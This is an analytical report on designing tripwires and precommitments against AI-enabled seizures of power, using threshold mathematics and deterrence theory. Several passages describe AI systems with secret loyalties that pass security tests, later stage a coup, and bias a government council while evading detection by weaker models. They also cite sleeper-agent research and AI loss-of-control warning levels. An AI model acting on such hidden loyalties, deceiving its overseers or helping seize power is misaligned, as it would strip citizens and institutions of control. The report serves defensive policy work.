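# Tripwires and precommitments against irreversible AI-enabled seizures of power

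## What would count as an irreversible AI-enabled seizure of power, and what is a tripwire?

An AI-enabled seizure of power occurs when one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to gain control over a state or society outside lawful limits. Researchers who study this worry that it could succeed even in an old democracy, and that the people behind it might never have to give the power back. One proposed defence is a tripwire, in which those who would have to resist agree beforehand on what sign to watch for, how strong it must be before they act, and what they will then do.

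Suppose a parliament is buying armed robots that can do the work of soldiers. It passes a law requiring an inspector to check every three months what share of the robots a single official can command without a second person's consent. If the share exceeds 5 percent, the treasury stops paying for new robots within a week, and payments resume only after two consecutive inspections find the share below 5 percent. The sign is the share of robots under one person's command, the threshold is 5 percent, and the response is the stop on payments. Real constitutions contain similar but simpler devices, such as the South Korean rule that parliament used to vote down the president's martial law within hours in December 2024.

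The robot law also involves a precommitment, which binds a person or institution to a later action by ensuring that they can't avoid it or will be worse off if they do. Without the precommitment, parliament would only have announced that it might become concerned in the future.

### Seizure, entrenchment and degrees of irreversibility

A seizure of power can happen overnight or take a decade. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described both forms in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. In a military coup, senior officers send battalions to occupy important buildings and declare over the radio that they have won. In an executive coup, the head of government gradually removes the checks on the office by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and rewriting the law. Davidson's best example of an executive coup is Venezuela,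 which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Most observers counted it as authoritarian by 2020, though it is hard to name the day it changed.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for extreme AI-driven power concentration. First, AI must enable an actor to acquire power, defined as the ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Second, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A company with sole use of the best AI model so far meets only the first condition. A junta that uses AI to take a capital but falls a year later does not meet the third.

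Stead and Hobbs's definition concerns global disempowerment, so it might exclude a permanent dictatorship in one small country, even though the people who live there would have suffered a seizure of power. National tripwires need a lower threshold. The definition also creates a timing problem, because entrenchment, the condition in which nobody can any longer remove or effectively contest those in power, becomes evident only after attempts at removal have failed. A tripwire therefore has to rely on signs that an actor is acquiring power, when the actor's intentions may still be unclear or even innocent.

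Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Some seizures of power are hard to undo, but ordinary pressure can still reverse them. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the officers eventually handed power to a more democratic government. Other regimes end only by force. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, made this point in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi about Nazi Germany, which ended because other powers conquered it. The most extreme case would be a regime that nobody inside or outside the country could undo.

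AI might produce such a regime by closing off the ways rulers have lost power in the past. Stead and Hobbs describe several. Generals and ministers can turn on a leader, but loyal AI systems could do their jobs. Citizens can withhold their labour or refuse to serve, but this matters little if machines do the work and the fighting. Rival countries can catch up and apply pressure, unless a lead in AI keeps widening by itself. Leaders die and values drift, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead leader's values. A society may also come to depend so heavily on the regime's AI that it has nothing to switch to. Hadshar adds that AI might let several such regimes enforce a permanent division of territory and resources among themselves, though she is unsure the technology will allow it. A regime would probably have to block most of these routes to losing power at once to be impossible to remove,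 even by force. Blocking two or three might leave force as the only remedy. If a tripwire triggers only after that point, stopping the regime could take a war, when a budget vote might have been enough earlier.

### The argument from human cooperation

Most of this rests on the observation that even dictators need other people, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar set out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and a large workforce to run the economy. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, so a would-be ruler has to persuade them, reward them or share power with them. If enough people find a plan abhorrent, it fails because too few are willing to carry it out.

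A small part of a military can be enough to seize power. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh explains military coups as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot one another and would rather be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters who hold a tenth of the army, the main buildings and the radio station can win if the other nine tenths, unsure of each other, stay put. Davidson told AXRP that it would likewise be enough for 10 percent of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person, if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A tripwire set at half the army's robots would therefore be triggered far too late.

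If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and those machines obey one person, that person needs no supporters before a coup, and strikes have no force after it. Even the people who helped become replaceable. If the machines don't answer to one person, AI can instead make a coup harder. In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that AI systems built to follow the law and report suspicious orders might resist misuse better than people do, since they are harder to intimidate. The risk therefore depends a good deal on whose instructions the systems prioritize when institutions hand work over to them.

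Forethought names three risk factors:

- AI systems that staff an institution may be loyal to its leader, where human staff would have had loyalties of their own.
- AI systems may carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, deliberately built in, to serve one person or group.
- One person or small group may have exclusive access, meaning that nobody else can use the most capable AI systems.

One scenario, assembled from Forethought's examples, contains all of them. A leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers overrule them, arguing that these would hurt productivity. The chief executive now has a tireless AI research staff that nobody outside the company can match, and tells it to build a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of AI. No human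 employee needs to know. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces eventually buy robots that run on one of them. The robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

Davidson said in the July interview that secret loyalties of this kind more or less require AI to do most AI research, and that many of his scenarios need robots able to match soldiers on the ground. He also thought that drones and automated surveillance well short of that level could help a coup that already had some legitimacy, such as a president's backing. On detection, Forethought points to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can hide a goal, but not that a loyalty would survive generations of retraining and outside testing, as the secret-loyalty scenario requires.

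### A route without a coup

Hadshar has also described how power could become concentrated without a coup. Her 2025 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, includes a scenario about a fictional company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI development into one classified project under a council, where Apex holds three of nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI systems, but the attempt fails after the council's economic models predict disaster. The council's AI systems are secretly favouring Apex, but less advanced models cannot find evidence of this. By 2035 Apex's executives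 could take over openly but do not need to.

Besides outright power grabs, two mechanisms concentrate power in this story. First, governments have a selfish reason to look after citizens who work and pay taxes, and that reason weakens when a few companies pay instead. Second, people who rely on AI advisers to follow a fast-changing world may get advice that is biased towards the advisers' makers. Hadshar told Qureshi that she does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines elections in which parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI systems and the candidates compete over handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

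Little in the Apex story is plainly illegal apart from the bias hidden in the council's systems, yet it ends in entrenchment. This is a problem for tripwires because the clearest triggers are unlawful acts, and a tripwire that depends on one might never go off. But a tripwire triggered by lawful growth in influence will also go off for merely successful companies and popular governments.

### How likely is it?

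There are few estimates of the risk, and they are rough. In the July 2025 interview, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years was about 10 percent, compared with perhaps 2 percent from existing political trends without AI. When asked about the next five years, he gave no figure. He said there was a risk, but only because AI might soon automate AI research.

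A month later he gave AXRP the same rough estimate of 10 percent, with no time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought it likely that very few companies would build the most capable systems, that the government could take control of them if it tried, and that chief executives would want somewhat more power than they had. He was less sure that an executive would attempt something as egregious as a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work technically. If those two doubtful steps had a 40 percent chance each, the result would be 16 percent. He added that the company route and the government route were separate, so the total should perhaps be higher.

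In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reported the results of a survey of 350 experts that bears less directly on the question. Respondents put democratic backsliding and regulatory capture among their top concerns. They worried about regulatory capture because they feared that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. The survey measured concern and did not estimate the probability of either outcome.

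There are good reasons to doubt that AI will lead to a seizure of power. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out by default. AI may stop improving at a fairly low level in skills such as persuasion or AI research. If automated research yields only a modest speed-up, no developer will keep a long lead. People who hold power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening. And someone plotting a coup may not trust the AI to stay loyal afterwards. A low limit on AI's research skills looks less likely at the end of 2026 than when Hadshar wrote the article, but the other reasons are about as strong as they were.

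*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, raises the more basic objection that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The Apex story at least offers an explanation, in which advisers are captured and taxpayers become irrelevant, but many warnings go no further than predicting that power will be concentrated. For tripwires, the objection implies that observers should track the health of courts, legislatures and the press as closely as the size of anyone's computing stock.

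Hadshar also worries that countermeasures could backfire. Publicity may give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead rival groups to grab it for fear that another will. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but may make it easier for a president to do so.

### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has seven parts, and the imaginary robot law has all of them.

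| Part | What it settles | In the robot law |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to observe | Share of robots one official can command alone |
| Threshold | The value or event that triggers the response | More than 5 percent |
| Observer | Who measures, and with what access | The inspector, every three months |
| Decision-maker | Who declares the threshold crossed | The inspector, without a vote in parliament |
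| Response | What happens next | The treasury stops paying for new robots |
| Deadline | How soon it must happen | Within a week |
| Rule for standing down | What ends the response | Two inspections in a row below the line |

If any one of them is left out, an ambitious official can exploit the gap. An observer without access to the command software can count only what the defence ministry chooses to show. If the head of government decides whether the line has been crossed, a leader attempting an executive coup can block the response. The deadline is needed because a response can work only during the closing window, a period that shrinks as the actor gains power. The rule for standing down limits the damage from a false alarm, which is a response triggered when no seizure was coming. A miss is a real attempt that triggers no response or triggers one too late.

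Existing proposals offer many indicators but few thresholds or responses. When asked what one could track, Davidson listed the capability gap between the top AI labs and everyone else, AI companies' revenues, how far governments and armies have automated, how much legislatures and courts can learn about the use of dangerous capabilities, and standard measures of democratic health, such as press freedom. He gave no thresholds or responses for these. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, which is close to a threshold, but it does not say how many systems that would be.

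The most careful work on thresholds concerns dangers other than seizures of power. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses "tripwire" more narrowly, for an AI capability that should trigger burdensome precautions, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. The precautions are set out in an if-then commitment, a promise to take them if an AI system shows the capability. Karnofsky wants each tripwire to rest on a plausible threat with a non-trivial chance of causing losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of causing losses above $10 billion. He also wants its wording to be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions, even if it is impractical for routine use. An AI model that passes this test should be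 treated as dangerous.

None of his six candidates is a seizure of power, although three of them (mass persuasion, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the automation of AI research) would help someone attempting one. The method is also hard to apply to a seizure, because a limit eval tests a model, while the danger of a seizure depends on who controls the model. A system that threatens a democracy when only one person can use it may protect that democracy when the legislature, the courts and rival companies can use it too.

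Most proposed responses are standing precautions. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. It wants these measures in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup, but none of them is triggered by a specific warning sign. Chatham House, the London policy institute, does propose red lines whose breach would activate protocols that institutions had agreed beforehand. Its example is the reporting of threats in AI-enabled biological weapons design.

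Observers and decision-makers get less attention in these proposals. Karnofsky explicitly leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability aside. The most complete plan is William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), whose threshold is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. A panel of experts would decide when that threshold had been crossed, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as indicators. The United States would have promised in advance to respond by pausing frontier AI development for a month and hosting a convention, whose agenda would include how to protect democracy once armies and police are automated. MacAskill leaves the benchmark values open. His trigger is also the pace of AI progress, so a president could make a modest robot force personally loyal without setting it off. The pause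 would end after a month unless the convention extended it, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a rule for standing down.

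## How should a threshold weigh false alarms against acting too late?

Whoever supplies the missing numbers has to accept more false alarms if the threshold is low or more misses if it is high. Better evidence would reduce both, but it tends to arrive when little time is left to act. When a president first puts loyalists in charge of a military AI programme, the motive may be efficiency, and a court can still undo the appointments. By the time the motive is clear, the programme may be strong enough for the president to ignore the court.

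Scholars of technology call the general form of this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Change is difficult later, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, because by the time a technology's harms are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed and obstruct control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

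Someone seizing power can also use the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country with a temporary lead in AI could make it permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation while its influence lasts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could also decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded authority. Researchers still need to find the tipping points.

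### The simplest rule

Suppose that a parliament has one response available, which costs C whether or not anyone was planning a seizure. Let L be the loss if a seizure succeeds, p the probability that the suspected attempt is real, and e the probability that the response stops a real attempt. If parliament does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it responds, it pays C, and a seizure still succeeds with probability p(1 − e), so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Responding leaves the smaller loss when

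p > C / (eL)

If C is 1, L is 100 and e is 0.5, parliament should act once p exceeds 2 percent. C and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. C has to include every harm from a false alarm, such as delayed contracts, the disgrace of innocent officials and the public's loss of trust in the next alarm.

This threshold is a probability, whereas the 5 percent in the imaginary robot law is a share of robots. To convert one to the other, the drafters would have to estimate how likely a seizure is at each share of robots under one person's command, and set the limit at the share where that likelihood reaches C/(eL). Stopping payments for a few weeks does little harm, so they could set the limit quite low.

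### From a warning sign to a probability

People often overestimate how much they can infer from a warning sign. In an example with invented numbers, observers watch 10,000 situations in which an official or a company is gaining control of powerful AI. Of these, 200 are real attempts to seize power, so the base rate, meaning the share of real attempts before anyone has seen a warning sign, is 2 percent. The warning sign is an order to stop keeping activity logs for a military AI system, and it appears in 80 percent of real attempts and 5 percent of harmless cases.

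Observers will see the sign in 160 of the 200 real attempts and in 490 of the 9,800 harmless cases. So 160 of the 650 alarms are real, and p is about 25 percent. The sign is sixteen times as likely to appear in a real attempt as in a harmless case, but about three in four alarms are false because there are 49 times as many harmless cases.

Observers could require a second sign before they raise the alarm. Suppose the second sign has the same error rates as the first, and that among real attempts, and likewise among harmless cases, seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Both signs then appear in 128 of the 200 real attempts and about 25 harmless cases, which raises p to about 84 percent. But the observers now miss 72 real attempts instead of 40.

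Whether parliament should require the second sign depends on how much harm the response does, which is C. A case that shows only the first sign still has about a 6 percent chance of being real. When C is 1, that is well above the 2 percent threshold, so parliament should respond to the first sign alone. If C were more than about 3.2, it should require both.

False alarms also add up. If inspectors check twenty harmless actors every quarter for a sign with a 5 percent false alarm rate, they will raise one false alarm a quarter on average. After a few years, officials may respond to alarms slowly or not at all, which would lower e when a real attempt occurs.

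### What waiting costs

The calculations so far assume that a response works equally well whenever it comes. Now suppose that delay can weaken it, and that parliament has seen one sign and can either act now or wait until it is certain. Acting now is worth the loss parliament can expect to prevent minus the loss the response itself causes, which is 0.246 × 0.5 × 100 − 1, or about 11.3. If parliament waits, it causes that second loss only when the attempt is real, but the response may be weaker by then. If e, the share of the loss a response prevents, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, waiting is worth 0.246 × (0.05 × 100 − 1), or about 1.0. Waiting is better than acting now only if e stays above about 0.47.

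Parliament should therefore wait for complete certainty only if waiting makes its response less effective by no more than about three percentage points. Waiting avoids a false alarm, which does only 1 unit of harm, but risks a society worth 100. If the response does 10 units of harm, waiting is better unless e drops below about 0.19. At 20 units, parliament should not act on one sign at all.

Having little time left to act is thus a strong reason to take steps with small downsides immediately, but a much weaker reason to take steps with large downsides. An exercise on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is favoured when learning is slow and the climate might tip fast. A plot to seize power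 looks more like the case for early action, since the plotters hide the evidence and AI may speed up their work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels for a related danger, AI systems that escape human control. The levels show how the evidence improves as responses become less effective. At level 1, the signs appear only in research settings. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, the danger is beyond doubt, but corrective measures no longer work, so a response with serious downsides would be pointless.

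Small first steps can also slow the fall in e. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that must decide whether to adopt AI while it is still improving. A firm can commit at once, wait, or pay for a small pilot project, which has value only because it changes what the firm can do when it decides later. By the same logic, a first step against a suspected seizure should either produce evidence, as an order to preserve the logs does, or keep a stronger response available, as a stop on payments for new robots does. Calling a minister to a public hearing might do neither and also warn the plotters. According to the paper, an option is real only if its holder can credibly use it later, so a parliament gains very little by suspending payments if it has no power to cancel the contract.

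### Choices that cannot be undone

The economics of irreversible choices began with two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

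To see why, suppose that a road is worth 10 and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with even odds (again, invented numbers). The forest's average value is 9, so planners who compare averages will build. But if they wait until they know the forest's value, they can build if it is 0 and preserve the forest if it is 18. Waiting is therefore worth 14 on average, compared with 10 for building now, which removes the choice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the value of the information gained by such a delay "quasi-option value".

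An entrenched seizure of power is like the lost forest. A society that lets it happen can no longer use anything it learns afterwards, so the reason for delaying a road is here a reason for a parliament to act. But as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy may be irreversible as well as its benefits. A party may never recover from a ban, and a surveillance agency created for an emergency may outlive it by decades. If both inaction and the response could do permanent damage, the best choice is often a response that expires unless somebody renews it. Even this is only a presumption, because the irreversibility effect holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices. With partial measures, the prospect of learning more can sometimes favor the less reversible option.

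Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, apply the idea to a technology that a firm scales up irreversibly. Society learns about its dangers both by using more of it and as time passes. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period and changes as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. If the firm learns something that makes it go slower than the cap, society benefits. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon, so it needs no binding promise.

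A limit on how many robots an army may add each quarter would work similarly. However, the model assumes that the regulator can always impose an unlimited penalty on a firm that exceeds the cap. That assumption becomes less realistic the longer an attempt to seize power lasts, because whoever is seizing power is trying to escape any penalty.

### How far ahead of the danger to set the line

Even if a parliament acts on the first sign of danger, its response takes time to work, and the danger keeps growing in the meantime. The research group METR tracks one measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

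Suppose a legislature needs nine months to investigate, pass a law and enforce it. Nine months is 2.5 doublings, or a factor of about 5.7. If the best system could handle 27-hour tasks when the alarm sounded, its successors could handle tasks of about 150 hours, nearly four working weeks, by the time the response arrived. If the response stops working at some level of capability, the threshold can be no higher than about 18 percent of that level. Inspecting only every three months could add three months to the lag, and the threshold would then have to fall to about a tenth of that level.

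Under the robot law, payments stop within three months and a week of one official's share passing 5 percent. If the danger grew as fast as time horizons, a margin of about 1.9 would cover that delay. A faster response needs a smaller margin, so the threshold can be higher and cause fewer false alarms for the same protection.

Time horizons are only an example of pace here, since they don't measure anybody's power. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size would put the nine-month factor between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threshold stated in hours would need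 to allow for that error too, which would raise the margin from 5.7 to about 13.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, where current systems are, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple, so the factor of 5.7 should be a reasonable guide for them.

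A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an estimate based on METR's method with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, and the gap was growing. If seizing power is more like messy office work than a benchmark, a margin of 5.7 is too cautious.

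The number could also be too small. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which concluded that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, a nine-month lag would span five doublings, or a factor of 32. Legislators would do better to write the calculation into law instead of the number, and to have someone update the doubling time regularly. That person will need reliable measurements, but METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its published figures cover only public models.

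### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows the base rate, because no one has yet carried out a full AI-enabled seizure of power and it is unclear which situations to count. In the invented example, one sign would raise p to only 3 percent if the base rate were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, and to 64 percent if it were 10 percent. Davidson's rough guess of a 10 percent risk in the United States over thirty years comes to about 0.35 percent a year. With that as the base rate for a yearly check, the same sign would raise p to about 5 percent.

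Parliament can instead ask how high the base rate must be before one sign justifies a given response. The answers below assume that L is 100, e is 0.5 and the error rates are the same as before.

| Cost of the response (C) | Probability needed to act | Base rate at which one sign is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 40% | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 20% |

People who disagree widely about the base rate can still agree on the response in the top row, but they will not agree on the one in the bottom row and should ask for more evidence before anyone uses it. The sign's error rates are guesses too, although observers can estimate the false alarm rate from how often the sign appeared in years when nothing happened. The share of real attempts it would catch is harder to estimate, especially if plotters know the threshold and stay below it.

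Signs also tend to appear together for innocent reasons. A war scare could lead a government both to buy more robots and to classify more documents. If half the harmless cases with the first sign also showed the second, seeing both would raise p to about 34 percent, not 84 percent. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes that groups of experts draw causal graphs to find early warning signs of major advances in AI. A similar graph for seizures of power could show which signs share a cause, so nobody counts the same evidence twice.

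The main problem is the size of L. An irreversible dictatorship might harm every later generation, so someone could reasonably put the loss at a million times the cost of a response. With e at 0.5, the threshold would then be 0.0002 percent, and almost any ambitious politician or successful company would exceed it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst loss of control should make the risk a national security priority. A 5 percent threshold is sensible for monitoring, which is cheap, but a government that arrested people at 5 percent would be wrong nineteen times in twenty.

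Part of the answer is that the simple formula leaves out a danger. Emergency powers strong enough to stop a seizure may be strong enough to carry one out. Let q be the probability that the response itself ends in a seizure with the same loss L. Parliament should then act only when

p > (C/L + q) / e

As the loss L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, but q/e doesn't change. If a response has a 5 percent chance of turning into a seizure (q) and a 50 percent chance of stopping one (e), nobody should use it while p is below 10 percent, however large the loss. A brief stop on payments can have a far lower threshold because its q is near zero.

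Rights can also set fixed limits on the response. Legislators can rule out some measures, such as detention without charge or cancelling an election, at any value of p, and use the formula only to choose among the rest. Giving detention a very high C would not rule it out, because a large enough L would still outweigh it. With fixed limits, an attempt may succeed because only a forbidden measure could have stopped it. The argument for accepting this risk is that the people who estimate L in a crisis often benefit from a high figure, and a president who can suspend rights by predicting a catastrophe already has the means for an executive coup.

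## Why agree on the response in advance, and what makes the agreement believable?

A parliament that fixes thresholds and responses before a crisis can't use some of what it would later learn about the suspect, the technology and the downsides of acting, so it needs a reason to commit early. Legislators may expect to lose their nerve or their judgment in the crisis, they may want to discourage anyone from trying to seize power, or they may want to help people who would have to resist together to act at the same moment.

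### Protection against one's own later weakness

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000). In the later book's first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, he describes how people protect themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and time-inconsistency, which makes a plan lose its appeal when the moment comes to carry it out. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

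A parliament has all of these weaknesses. A war scare may make members rally to the president, and a party that distrusted executive power may like it better once its own leader is in office. Stopping payments for robots also looks easier in a draft law than on the day it idles factories and starts a quarrel with a popular government. The imaginary robot law removes the option of continuing to pay, because the treasury loses its authority to do so. It also restrains a parliament that panics, since it gives nobody the authority to make arrests.

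In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses had at least warned them that he would fall under a spell. A parliament that repeals the robot law five years later may be under a similar influence, or it may have learned that the law was a mistake. Nobody can write a rule to distinguish these cases, but legislators can slow the repeal down, for instance by requiring two votes with an election in between, although this would also keep a bad law in force longer.

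Elster came to doubt that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also put wax in his rowers' ears. A majority that expects to lose the next election could write thresholds that only its opponents will reach. One test of good faith is whether the law restricts the people who wrote it from the day it passes.

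A tripwire has to bind whoever ends up controlling the AI systems, so binding others is not a defect in itself. Elster quotes Spinoza, who held that ministers obey a king completely when they refuse a command that breaks the kingdom's fundamental laws. This arrangement depends on ministers who can refuse. If AI systems take over the ministers' work, developers would have to train those systems to put the law above the leader's orders.

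### Deterring an attempt

Elster notes that people sometimes bind themselves to anger, as well as against it, to get their way. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of deterrence on this kind of self-binding. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he describes a soldier with a bridge behind him. An enemy who expects the soldier to run will keep advancing. If the soldier burns the bridge, the enemy has to consider what he will do when he cannot retreat. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone spotted an option that the defender had neglected to destroy. Merely announcing a response is a weak deterrent because the other side expects the defender to reconsider and give it another chance.

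Schelling's most famous example was the American garrison in West Berlin. Its seven thousand soldiers could not stop the Red Army, but he argued that if they were killed, the United States could not stay out of the fight. Strategists use "tripwire" to mean a small force like this, whose purpose is to make a larger response certain. The word has a broader meaning elsewhere in this report.

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) conclude that tripwire forces deter much less than strategists have assumed. In March 1949, North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there, and declined after Kim said as many as 20,000, beside a South Korean army of about 60,000. By September, the North Koreans put the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950,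 after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. He still took American intervention seriously, but he expected it to come too late. The Americans did intervene, so even a response that is carried out can fail to deter if the attacker expects to win before it arrives.

Reiter and Poast also doubt that casualties force a government to act. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so there may have been nothing for the garrison there to deter.

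This evidence has limits. Reiter and Poast study three cases, and the third is a hypothetical about what Germany would have done in 1914 if British troops had already been in Belgium. Much besides troop numbers changed in Asia between 1949 and 1950, including the Communist victory in China. In a dissertation on when small forces do deter, Slack argues that scholars underestimate the political power of these forces. A would-be dictator also differs from a foreign army because prosecutors can charge the plotters if the plot fails.

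Still, Stalin's reasoning about speed applies to any quick seizure. An official who can seize power in a weekend has little to fear from a court that will rule months later. The robot law might deter an official from building up a personal force over several years, because the money would stop while the force was still small. It would not deter someone who already commanded enough robots, since stopping the money would not take them away.

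### Helping people resist together

An institution that responds alone may lose. If a court rules against a president while the police, the civil service and the public wait to see what happens, the president can ignore the ruling. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A simple version has a ruler and two groups, A and B.

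1. The ruler decides whether to commit a transgression, such as defying a court.
2. Each group decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do.
3. If both groups resist, the transgression fails. Otherwise the ruler gets away with it.

Suppose that resisting costs a group 1 whatever happens, and that defeating the transgression is worth 3 to each group. These numbers are invented.

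| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 0 |
| A stays quiet | A gets 0, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A thinks B will resist with probability r, A can expect 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 from resisting and 0 from staying quiet. So A should resist only if r is above one third, and B faces the same calculation. Both groups would rather resist together than stay quiet together, but each will stay quiet if it expects the other to. If the ruler expects both to resist, obeying the limits is in the ruler's own interest. Political scientists call such limits self-enforcing, because they hold without a higher authority to enforce them.

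A public line raises r, the chance that the other group will resist. Suppose the ruler does something ambiguous. Each group thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other sees it as a transgression, and a 60 percent chance that the other would resist if it did. Then r is 0.30, just under the threshold of one third, and both stay quiet. Now suppose a law had defined the act as a breach years earlier, and an inspector publicly announces that it has happened. The chance that the other group recognises the breach rises to 95 percent, r rises to 0.57, and both have reason to resist. Each group can also work out that the other has made the same calculation, which makes resistance even less likely in the first case and even more likely in the second.

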